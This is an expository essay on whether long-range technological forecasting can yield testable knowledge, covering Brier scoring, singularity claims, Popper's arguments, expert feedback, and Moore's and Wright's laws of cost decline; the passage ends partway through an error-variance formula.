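# Whether long-range technological forecasting can accumulate testable knowledge

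## What counts as a long-range forecast, a test and a singularity claim

Long-range technological forecasting tries to say what technology will exist, how well it will work or how it will change society a decade or more from now. In the 1960s and 1970s, forecasters published expectations for the year 2000 about data storage, robots, power stations and satellites. Today's forecasters publish expectations about artificial intelligence. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines a *long-range forecast* as a statement about the world ten or more years after the statement is made. The ten-year threshold is a convention. The EA Forum, a discussion site, borrows it in its glossary but adds that there is no generally accepted definition.

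Long-range forecasters get feedback slowly. Someone who forecasts monthly sales can correct their errors a dozen times a year, but a thirty-five-year-old who forecasts thirty years ahead finds out the result at sixty-five, with little time left for a second attempt. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes feedback on accuracy as critical for turning professional knowledge into accurate judgement. Tetlock and his colleagues collected forecasts in 1988 and 1997 and could not score all the 25-year ones until 2022. One of their questions, about the use of nuclear weapons in combat, runs to 2097. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the subject for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, thought the ideal evidence would be a series of experiments comparing forecasting methods, each of which would take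 at least ten years to produce results. How researchers could learn from such forecasts depends partly on what they accept as a test.

### Settling and scoring a forecast

*Resolution* is the settling of a forecast as true or false by criteria fixed in advance. Tetlock and colleagues asked, for each of a list of countries, how likely it was to declare officially that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion behind the declaration. They hold such questions to a "clairvoyance test": a person who could see the future should be able to answer without asking the researchers what they meant. They concede that their own wording did not always pass. (Statisticians also use "resolution" for skill at beating the base rate, which is a different thing.)

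The usual score for resolved forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average of (f − x)² over all the forecasts, where f is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse 0.30 by claiming certainty. Judging a forecaster also takes many forecasts. One who says 90% ten times and is right nine times averages 0.09, which is good. The one miss scores 0.81, but a forecaster whose 90% forecasts are well judged should miss about one in ten. If that miss were the person's only long-range forecast, nobody could tell bad luck from bad judgement.

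How impressive a score is depends on how hard the questions were. The *base rate* is how often events of a given kind have happened in a comparable set of cases. Of the 42 nuclear questions that Tetlock and colleagues posed at the 25-year range, five resolved as "yes", a base rate of 12%. The rate depends on the choice of comparable set, and the researchers point out that they could have lowered theirs at will by adding countries like Iceland and Fiji. For a technology that has never existed, it is not obvious which set to use.

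A *baseline* is a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the past rate continues", that a forecast must beat to show skill. On those 42 questions, assigning every country a probability of zero scores about 0.12. Assigning every country 12% scores about 0.105, although no one in 1988 or 1997 could have known that figure. A forecaster who scored 0.15 would therefore do far better than a coin but worse than someone who always predicted no change.

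The Brier score combines two abilities. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. The rule that assigns 12% to every case is perfectly calibrated over the set but has no discrimination. A forecaster who gives 60% to each of the five cases that came true and 40% to all the rest sorts them perfectly, but the probabilities are badly calibrated, and the score is 0.16, worse than "no change". In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later commentary, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) measure discrimination separately, on a scale where 0.5 is pure guessing and 1 is perfect sorting.

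### Three demands on a claim

People who call a forecast "untestable" may mean that no observation could settle it, that none will settle it soon enough to be useful, or that settling it would teach later forecasters nothing.

Whether a forecast is testable in principle depends mostly on its wording. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is testable. A 1964 forecast that automation would advance by 2000 from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is too vague. Muehlhauser, who quotes both, asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else, or if it merely beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions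 of users. Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, but researchers who later tried to check found two sources, neither with a figure for that year.

A forecast can be precise without being testable within a useful time. Moore's law is the observation that the capacity of computer hardware doubles about every two years, so anyone could check it after two years, and again two years later. A forecast that extends the same curve to 2099 is just as precise, but the answer will come too late for anyone who must decide today what to fund or regulate.

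The requirement that results accumulate applies more to the research around a forecast than to the forecast itself. Research is *cumulative* when later work uses, corrects or discards earlier results instead of starting again. Moore's law meets this requirement too. An economic review by Bloom and colleagues found that the doubling continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough labour and capital to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), takes this finding as a reason to doubt that the trend can last. The finding did not overturn the trend, but it changed what one may infer from it, because anyone who extrapolates the trend now has to explain where the extra researchers will come from.

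A 1975 forecast that a satellite relay system would carry data at gigabit rates by 2000 is clear enough to settle. But it has no probability and no baseline, so later forecasters can learn whether it was right but not how to adjust their own forecasts. Muehlhauser found that forecasters in long-range exercises seldom quantified their confidence. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies, or paid by the same funders, had ever gone back to check the forecasts.

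### The singularity hypothesis

All these demands are hard for forecasts of a technological singularity to meet. A *singularity hypothesis* is the claim that some quantity, usually machine intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate and cause a break in human history. Thorstad takes this definition from a 2012 volume of essays by Amnon Eden and co-authors.

Singularity claims can be about quantities other than intelligence. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. It is now 2026, and the forecast has failed. Growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I*, defined a singularity more narrowly, requiring superintelligence as well as acceleration and discontinuity. He also concluded that what he calls "pulp"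 singularities are not scientific hypotheses.

The difficulty in measuring intelligence is choosing a unit. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept that applies to machines, and suggests François Chollet's definition as one possible measure. Chollet defines intelligence roughly as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and the benchmark is a set of abstract puzzles. This would at least allow a test, but a percentage score on a fixed set of puzzles can't exceed 100, so it could not by itself show a thousandfold increase.

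"Accelerating" can describe absolute growth, the amount added per year, or relative growth, the percentage added per year. A quantity that doubles every two years accelerates in absolute terms while its relative growth stays constant, and it takes about twenty years to grow a thousandfold. At 2% a year the same increase takes almost 350 years. Many writers on the singularity therefore assume faster, *hyperbolic* growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the quantity goes to infinity at the end of the second year. Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Most of Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis are to growth assumptions of this sort.

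Writers differ on how far machine intelligence must exceed human intelligence to bring about the discontinuity. Loosemore and Goertzel set a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Neither description would pass the clairvoyance test as a resolution criterion.

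The best-known version of the hypothesis comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now refers to the version of the singularity hypothesis in which machines that improve machines set off accelerating gains in intelligence.

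Good's argument is a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of what will happen if some stated condition holds. Nothing can directly confirm or refute it until someone builds an ultraintelligent machine. But Good also thought it "more probable than not" that such a machine would appear within the twentieth century, and none did. Any probability above 50% for an event that doesn't occur gives a Brier score above 0.25, so he scored worse on this question than he would have with a forecast of 50%.

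A defender of the argument can respond to the missed date by dropping the date and keeping the reasoning. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called a line of research with this structure a *research programme*. It has core assumptions and auxiliary ones that can be adjusted to protect the core when a prediction fails. Giving up an auxiliary assumption is not cheating in itself, since respectable sciences do it, but it makes a failed prediction less conclusive.

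### Three schools under one name

Some people use the word "singularity" for claims other than Good's argument. Yudkowsky (2007), an advocate of the intelligence explosion, distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

The *accelerating change* school, whose best-known member is Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the future to move at the pace of the past will underestimate it. In its strong form, it holds that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive. Because the school's members commit to dates, their claims are the easiest to prove wrong.

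The *event horizon* school, associated with the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is named after the boundary beyond which an observer cannot see. It holds that once minds smarter than humans exist, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman intelligence would do requires being at least as intelligent. Someone who accepts this claim can still forecast when such minds will appear, but not what happens afterwards. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "singularity", but Vinge notes in *The coming technological singularity* that John von Neumann had already used it, apparently with ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity.

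The *intelligence explosion* school descends from Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Yudkowsky's strong version, made by analogy with a nuclear chain reaction, is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to nine more in total before the process dies out, and at 0.99 it leads to ninety-nine. Above one, the process continues until it reaches a physical limit. The school makes a claim about how fast the process will go once it begins, but not about the year it will begin.

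The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argues that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts both the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. According to the first, that future should be unpredictable, and according to the second, progress should by then have outpaced Moore's law. Evidence for "the singularity" may therefore support one school and count against another.

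Some fifteen years later, a forum post titled *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* quoted Yudkowsky's definitions and tried to judge which school had been right. It concluded that accelerating change and the event horizon had been the most accurate and that a slow singularity was already under way. One commenter replied that there was "in fact, no singularity at this point". The poster and the commenter had the same definitions in front of them but disagreed about whether a singularity had begun.

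### Three positions

People disagree about whether long-range forecasting can build knowledge. Those Tetlock calls *sceptics* hold that forecasting at this range is futile and can yield no tested knowledge. Those he calls *meliorists* expect some questions to be predictable decades ahead and others not, a view that Tetlock and colleagues tested with their 25-year data. A third group, which Tetlock does not name, thinks a field can make a different kind of progress by improving its concepts, arguments and models, even while its predictions remain unsettled.

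## The case that long-range forecasting cannot build knowledge

Sceptics have several reasons for thinking long-range forecasting is futile, and a good reply to one may not answer the others. One reason is a point of logic, another comes from the study of chaotic systems, and the rest concern how forecasters learn and word their claims.

### Popper on the growth of knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, argued on logical grounds alone that nobody can predict the course of history. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized what he called "historicism", meaning theories, above all Marxism, that claim to find laws of historical development and use them to predict the next stage. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* explains the argument in his preface. The growth of knowledge strongly influences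 human history, he reasons, and we cannot predict by rational or scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict the future course of human history.

Few people dispute that knowledge shapes history. For example, a forecaster in 1930 who knew nothing of nuclear fission could not have foreseen the arms race of the 1950s. The argument depends on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had understood the internet well enough to explain how it would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

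Predicting a discovery does not always require making it. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that some people at the start of the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set. They knew what the invention would do, which is all a forecast needs. The essay's main objection is that Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so it is trivially true that we have none of it. It does not follow that we can't predict anything about what people will come to accept. Similarly, a professor who tells a class that they cannot know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to is correct, but he has not shown that the exam contains any such questions.

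Popper accepted that his short argument was not a proof. He said he had a proof elsewhere, which he published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. An outside observer might still predict them, but a whole society has no outside observer. Even so, someone who gives a rough estimate of when a capability will arrive, with a probability attached, claims much less than someone who predicts scientific results.

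Estimates must be rougher for some kinds of work than for others. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) separates "grind", which takes hard work and money, from "insight", which takes unexpected new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Predicted release dates for video games, for example, are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, although the games involve a lot of creative work. But mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem such as the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. If human-level AI requires insights, forecasters may not even know which ones.

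Popper's premise is therefore much more plausible for insight than for grind. Anyone who predicts human-level AI from the growth of computing power is treating AI development as grind. Armstrong and Sotala accept such a prediction only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and they found that many forecasters skip this step.

Popper also limited his own conclusion, saying that it ruled out predicting historical developments only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence them. He did not object to testing a social theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, written by a defender of Popper, summarises an objection from Max Daniel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that astronomers and climatologists already make long-run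 predictions. Popper's limits help answer this objection. He could accept the astronomy, since no discovery on Earth changes the date of an eclipse. Climate is a mixed case because future temperatures depend on emissions, which depend partly on what people invent. Climatologists deal with this by forecasting how much warming would follow from a given path of emissions, which is the kind of conditional prediction Popper allowed.

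These limits help technological forecasters less, because the growth of knowledge is their subject. They can still make conditional forecasts, as Good did. But Popper allowed conditional forecasts as a way of testing theories, and that works only if the condition sometimes holds. Economists can test forecasts about the effects of raising interest rates because many countries raise them, but Good's forecast cannot yet be tested this way because no society has built an ultraintelligent machine.

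Popper's argument survives only as an empirical claim. Richard McDonough, who thinks the argument refutes some but not all forms of historicism, says its basic idea is that an advance nobody could have foreseen might thwart any prediction about human development. That is true, but a forecaster can allow for it by saying 70% instead of 100%. The essay in Mises Wire concedes that people in the past failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and that this will probably continue. If so, forecasters need evidence of how often unforeseen discoveries upset forecasts of a given kind, which logic alone cannot establish. In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) also said that the critique goes too far, and discussed the sense in which researchers can study long-range futures falsifiably.

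### Small errors that grow

Sceptics also appeal to sensitivity to initial conditions, the "butterfly effect". In some systems, tiny differences in the starting point lead to very different outcomes. The standard example is weather, where a tiny error in a simulation's starting data spoils the forecast within weeks.

When errors grow exponentially, even large improvements in measurement extend a forecast only modestly. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of a system with an error of one part in a million, and the error doubles every year. After ten years the error is about one part in a thousand, which hardly matters. After twenty years it has grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, so it is as large as the quantity itself and the forecast is worthless. If the initial error were one part in a billion, the forecast would last thirty years, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.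 Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore adds only ten years, and another thousandfold improvement would add only ten more.

If the initial error is a fraction *e* of the whole and doubles every *d* years, the forecast lasts about *d* × log₂(1/*e*) years. If the error doubles every year, a forecast that lasts a century would require an initial error below one part in 10³⁰, which is far more precise than any social statistic.

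How long a forecast lasts depends far more on how quickly errors double than on the quality of the measurement. If an initial error of one in a million doubles every five years, the forecast lasts a century, and if it doubles every month, the forecast lasts twenty months. Meteorologists can estimate the doubling time from their simulations. Without a similar figure for technology, nobody can calculate whether the limit on technological forecasts is five years or five hundred.

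In Tetlock's earlier research, experts' accuracy declined toward chance for forecasts five years out, which he once attributed to butterfly dynamics. Tarsney replies in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* that this reading of the data may be too pessimistic, since accuracy stayed significantly above chance.

For some technological quantities, unlike the weather, the error in a forecast's timing grows in proportion to the length of the forecast. If a forecaster expects computing capacity to double every two years and it actually doubles every two and a half, the twenty-year forecast is a 1,024-fold increase and the real increase is 256-fold. The forecast is too high by a factor of four, but capacity reaches the predicted level in year twenty-five, only five years late. A few years of data are enough to reveal the slower rate.

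Armstrong and Sotala offer a rough test of a model's sensitivity. They imagine that history had gone slightly differently in some respect the model ignores, and ask whether the model would still hold. Moore's law does well. It seems to depend mainly on a market economy surviving and no major catastrophes occurring, since the efforts of many engineers in many fields average out.

The economist Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past technological revolutions to predict another, does worse. Suppose that Protestantism was a fluke due to Martin Luther and that the industrial revolution could not have happened without it. Then the date of the industrial revolution was partly an accident, but Hanson's model treats it as inevitable. Armstrong and Sotala argue that anyone who accepts the model must reject this account of history and many other plausible accounts of how societies develop,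 though they do not claim that this one is right.

Aggregates such as the price of computing are safer to forecast than events that depend on a few people, such as when somebody has a particular idea. The intelligence explosion may be hard to forecast for another reason. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction version, the outcome depends on whether each improvement triggers, on average, more or fewer than one further improvement. A forecaster who knew this average to within 2% might still be unable to say whether the process would take off or die out.

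The best reply to the argument from sensitivity is that people can often forecast averages even when they cannot forecast particular events. Nobody can forecast the weather in London on a given day ten years from now, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. A sceptic can accept this and answer that whatever is predictable over long spans is unimportant. In Tarsney's extreme example, someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be reasonably confident that it will still be there in a million years. For technology, the dispute is over whether anything is both predictable enough to forecast over long spans and important enough to be worth forecasting.

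### Skill without feedback

Even if parts of the future are predictable in principle, forecasters may have no way of learning to predict them. Psychologists have studied which tasks experts master and which they do not. Armstrong and Sotala combine the findings of James Shanteau with those of Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
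| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they judge things | they judge behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
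| they can analyse the problem objectively | they have only subjective analysis |
| they can break the problem into parts | they cannot break it into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Feedback is one of the most important conditions for building forecasting knowledge, and it works best when it is immediate. It takes about forty resolved forecasts to tell, with the usual statistical tolerances, whether someone's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time or only half the time. A weather forecaster who makes one such forecast a day can find out in six weeks, but someone who waits for each 25-year forecast to resolve before making the next would need a thousand years.

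When Armstrong and Sotala applied the list to AI timelines (predictions of when human-level AI will arrive), they found only one clearly favourable condition, which was that people expect errors and allow for them. Human-level AI had never existed, most of the experts would get no feedback on their predictions, and some openly relied on their feelings. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that we should expect AI timelines to be very poor, then checked this against a database of dated predictions.

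Critics of long-range forecasting also argue from disagreement among experts. People listen to experts because they assume that training and experience lead to correct conclusions. If many people with the same training and experience reach opposite conclusions, something else must be producing those conclusions, and an outsider has no special skill in choosing between them.

A separate problem is that the development being forecast may be unique. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, Popper argues that one cannot find a natural law by observing a single process. Someone who studies one developing caterpillar, however carefully, will not learn that it is going to turn into a butterfly, though anyone who has seen other caterpillars change can predict it. Forecasters of AI disagree about whether they have earlier cases to learn from. Some think AI resembles electricity or the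 steam engine, while those who expect a singularity think it has no precedent.

Armstrong and Sotala advise forecasters who lack feedback to break the problem into parts, practise on related tasks that give quick answers, publish interim predictions and turn their judgement into an explicit model. Simple models often do better than the experts who supplied the criteria for them. Armstrong and Sotala credit Hanson and Kurzweil with using some of these methods, but a surprisingly large number of forecasters used none. Even with these methods, skill at the parts may not carry over to the whole. Someone could learn to predict the price of computing accurately and still not know how much computing human-level AI requires.

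A forecaster can make forty 25-year forecasts at once. After 25 years there would be enough results to judge the forecasts, provided the outcomes were largely independent. But the results would all arrive together, so the forecaster could not use some of them to improve the other forecasts. Other people could learn from the results if somebody had kept the records. The lack of feedback is therefore a stronger argument against individual expertise than against a field accumulating knowledge over several generations.

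### Claims that survive any outcome

Forecasters can also avoid feedback by making claims that no outcome would refute, most simply by wording them vaguely. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and Armstrong and Sotala remark that readers must study his paper carefully to work out what would count as one. Other forecasters wrote "within thirty years" or "during this century", which could mean either a final deadline or a range with the most likely date in the middle.

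Some claims sound much stronger than they are. Bruce Edmonds used a mathematical result to argue that no intelligence can do better than average in every possible circumstance. As a forecast, this excludes almost nothing. It does not rule out human-level AI, as it first seems to, because it is compatible with a machine that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever encounter.

A forecaster can also move the deadline. Someone who said in 2000 that human-level AI was twenty years away, and said the same in 2010 and 2020, always had a current forecast that nobody could yet call wrong. This may often be evasion, as a sceptic would suspect, but an honest forecaster could do the same. If an event has a 3% chance of happening each year, it has an even chance of happening within about 23 years, whenever one starts counting. A forecaster who believed this would say "about 23 years"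 every year until it happened.

A forecast that gives an event a fixed chance each year is testable, but only slowly. If that chance is *f* and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ, the formula that Tetlock and colleagues use for accumulating risk. At 3% a year, this comes to 95% over a century. A hundred years without the event would therefore be strong evidence against the 3% figure, but twenty years without it would be unsurprising.

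The obvious remedy, replacing an elastic claim with one that people can check, can change what the claim means. Armstrong and Sotala try it on an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who held that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own "Gödel sentence", a statement about itself that its formal rules cannot prove. They substitute the claim that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI and that programmers will have to deal with it. The new claim is more likely to be true, but it is far less interesting, and Lucas could fairly say that it is not what he meant.

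Vagueness is a fault of particular forecasts rather than of long-range forecasting as such, since people can be vague about next year too. Armstrong and Sotala cite Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as one that anybody could check as it stands, though even that needs rules about who the judges are and how long they talk to the machine. Distance does make vagueness less risky for the forecaster, because someone who is vague about next year may have to explain themselves in twelve months, while someone who is vague about 2060 may never have to.

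### Whether scepticism can be tested

The charge of elasticity also applies to the sceptics. Tetlock and colleagues treat scepticism as a research programme in Lakatos's sense. They describe the core of what they call "Radical Skepticism" as follows:

- Complex social systems are so sensitive that tiny changes in initial conditions send history off course.
- The world is too noisy, and our measurements too crude, for anyone to detect these changes, let alone predict them.
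- Once history has gone off course, nobody can predict whether stabilising forces will bring it back or self-reinforcing ones will push it further away.
- Any apparent skill at long-range forecasting is therefore best explained as a lucky streak that will not last.

The assumption that successful forecasts were lucky protects the sceptic's other assumptions the most, because it can be applied to any success. It is testable in principle, since forecasters who were only lucky should do no better than anyone else on their next forecasts, but with 25-year forecasts that test takes another 25 years.

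Tetlock and his colleagues imagine a study in which experts beat both non-experts and simple statistical rules on every topic and at every range. Even then, a sceptic could redefine what counts as a meaningful long-range forecast or call the successes outliers. Sceptics could also apply a double standard, accepting welcome evidence if they can believe it but unwelcome evidence only if they must.

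Meliorists can explain away unfavourable results just as easily. If the experts in a study did no better than non-experts, and both groups were less accurate than the base rate, a meliorist could say that the sample was too small, that the researchers had recruited or trained the wrong people, or that the field did not yet understand its subject but soon would. Some of these excuses might be true. Tetlock and his colleagues conclude that neither position is falsifiable as it stands, and they propose scorecards to hold each side to commitments it makes in advance. They ask how much better forecasters would have to do before sceptics revised their view, and how badly the best forecasters would have to fail before meliorists revised theirs, but neither side has given a figure.

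## The case that some long-range questions can be forecast

Meliorists agree with sceptics that forecasts usually get less accurate the further ahead they reach, that unexpected shocks can defeat the best forecasters, and that experts are prone to fads, groupthink and self-promotion. But they think these problems are worse for some questions than for others. Tetlock and colleagues note that physicists find irreducible chance at the quantum scale but regularities that hold for billions of years at the cosmological scale. Economic growth, life spans and trade lie somewhere in between, and meliorists think researchers can find out where.

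Tetlock and his colleagues describe the core assumptions of "Moderate Meliorism" as follows:

- Complex systems are less sensitive to small changes in their starting conditions than sceptics suppose.
- Stabilising forces can hold a system near an equilibrium, which creates pockets of predictability.
- How long a pocket lasts depends on outside shocks, and some of these are themselves partly predictable.
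- How well people can forecast overall depends on the period of history, the outcome in question and the skill of the forecasters.

Saying only that some questions are predictable carries little risk, since a single success would prove it right. The claim becomes useful when the people making it say in advance which questions are predictable.

Tetlock and his colleagues compare long-range forecasting to structural engineering. Engineers can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but they can estimate how much the risk changes with the steepness of the hill, the type of soil, the depth of the foundations and the severity of storms. Similarly, nobody could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead, but someone might be able to estimate the risk that a border will move. The researchers also wanted to avoid questions that were too easy, such as whether Pakistan was more likely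 than Ireland to acquire nuclear weapons, which anyone could have answered in 1988. They therefore chose slow-moving variables that change in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

### Causal regularity

In *What is predictable?*, a commentary on Tetlock's study, Treisman (2023) proposed that the feasibility of long-range forecasting depends on *causal regularity*, roughly how consistently the same causes lead to the same outcome.

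Regularity also affects how much experts can add. Experts should have the largest advantage when a process has regularities that take study to notice. They have less of an advantage when a process is so regular that non-experts can predict it too, or so irregular that experts also fail. For example, it doesn't take a specialist to predict that Norway will not build nuclear weapons.

Treisman used this idea to explain why Tetlock's experts beat non-experts on nuclear proliferation but not on border changes. To build a bomb, a country needs the technology, the money and leaders who think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. A specialist can learn these conditions and apply them to one country after another. Borders move for reasons that vary from case to case, and few people are experts on secession in Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain all at once. Poast (2023) suggested a simpler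 explanation in *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, which is that proliferation is so technical that even a well-informed non-expert will almost certainly miss something.

Treisman and Poast both knew the results when they offered their explanations, so the results cannot test those explanations. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues suggest a new test, to run from 2024 to 2049, that would give some non-experts a checklist of the conditions for acquiring nuclear weapons. If causal regularity is the right explanation, a checklist should help them a good deal with questions about proliferation and much less with questions about borders.

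Treisman found that the effect of economic development on democratisation is more predictable over long periods than over short ones. This can happen when a slow cause pushes steadily in one direction while accidents, such as the death of a ruler, determine the timing. The prices of some technologies are also more predictable over long periods.

### Moore's and Wright's laws

The best-developed evidence for meliorism comes from the costs of technologies, which have had very different histories. After inflation, the price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) to $0.82 in 2013. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use these three cases to ask how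 far anyone can rely on such trends continuing.

People have generalised Moore's law from computer chips to other technologies. In its general form, it holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ, the *drift*, is the yearly rate of change in cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 10% a year.

*Wright's law*, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, relates cost to experience instead of time. It holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

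Y = aX^b

In the equation Y = aX^b, Y is the unit cost, X is the number of units produced so far, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative number. The cost reduction per doubling, or *learning rate*, is 1 − 2^b. If b is −0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so if the first unit costs $1,000, the thousandth will cost about $110. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches, found that a 1% increase in the total payload ever launched went with a 0.34% fall in the cost per kilogram, or about 21% per doubling.

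If Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas if Moore's law does, the government can wait for the cost to fall. Past data rarely show which law is right, because production of most of these technologies has grown roughly exponentially. If cumulative production X grows at a rate g, so that it is proportional to e^(gt), then Wright's law makes cost proportional to e^(bgt), which is Moore's law with a drift of b × g. With b at −0.32 and g at 0.31, the drift is −0.10.

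In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six such laws on 62 technologies. They used *hindcasting*, which means making forecasts from a past date using only earlier data, then comparing them with what happened. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law's forecast was much too high, the other's usually was too.

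The forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law will diverge when production stops growing exponentially. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, calculate that if solar and wind power kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Solar electricity would cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with slower growth in production. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

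### How wrong a trend forecast should be

Farmer and Lafond address the question of how anyone can know that solar power won't become expensive again. They calculate how large the errors of a trend forecast should be, then check the calculation against the histories of many technologies.

They treat the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's log cost, y(t), is last year's plus the drift plus a random shock, n(t). The shocks average zero, and their standard deviation, σ, measures how erratic the technology is. (Farmer and Lafond write K for this quantity.)

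Forecasters more commonly draw a straight line through the past data and expect the cost to return to that line after a bad year. In a random walk, the effect of a bad year is permanent, so the forecaster starts from today's cost. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gives better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

To forecast τ years ahead from m yearly changes in cost, one takes the average of those changes as the estimated drift and extends it from today's cost. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways:

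1. New shocks will occur. The sum of τ independent shocks, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ²τ.
2. The estimated drift will be slightly off. It is the average of m yearly changes, so its variance is σ²/m. The forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ² and gives σ²τ²/m.

The first source of error lies in the future and the second in the past, so they are independent and one can add the variances:

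error variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

New shocks cause most of the error in short forecasts. Error in the estimated drift contributes equally when the forecast is as long as the record it is based on, and dominates in longer forecasts. Even then, the typical error in log cost grows only about in proportion to the length of the forecast. A longer record also reduces the error substantially, whereas better measurement helps only a little in the chaotic systems that sceptics cite.

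For example, suppose a technology has a drift of −0.10 a year, a σ of 0.15 and 20 years of data. The central forecast for the change in its log cost over the next 20 years is 20 × −0.10 = −2, so the cost should fall to e⁻², or about 14%, of today's. The error variance is 0.15² × (20 + 400/20) = 0.9, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.95. The one-standard-deviation range is therefore −2.95 to −1.05, or 5% to 35% of today's cost. The actual cost should be within that range about two times in three.

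This range turns out to be too narrow. When Farmer and Lafond compared the formula with real data, the squared errors were about twice as large as it implied. They attributed this to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of shocks to come in runs, so that an unusually good year is more likely to follow another good year. They let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year, which changes the variance to σ²A*/(1 + θ²), where

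A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

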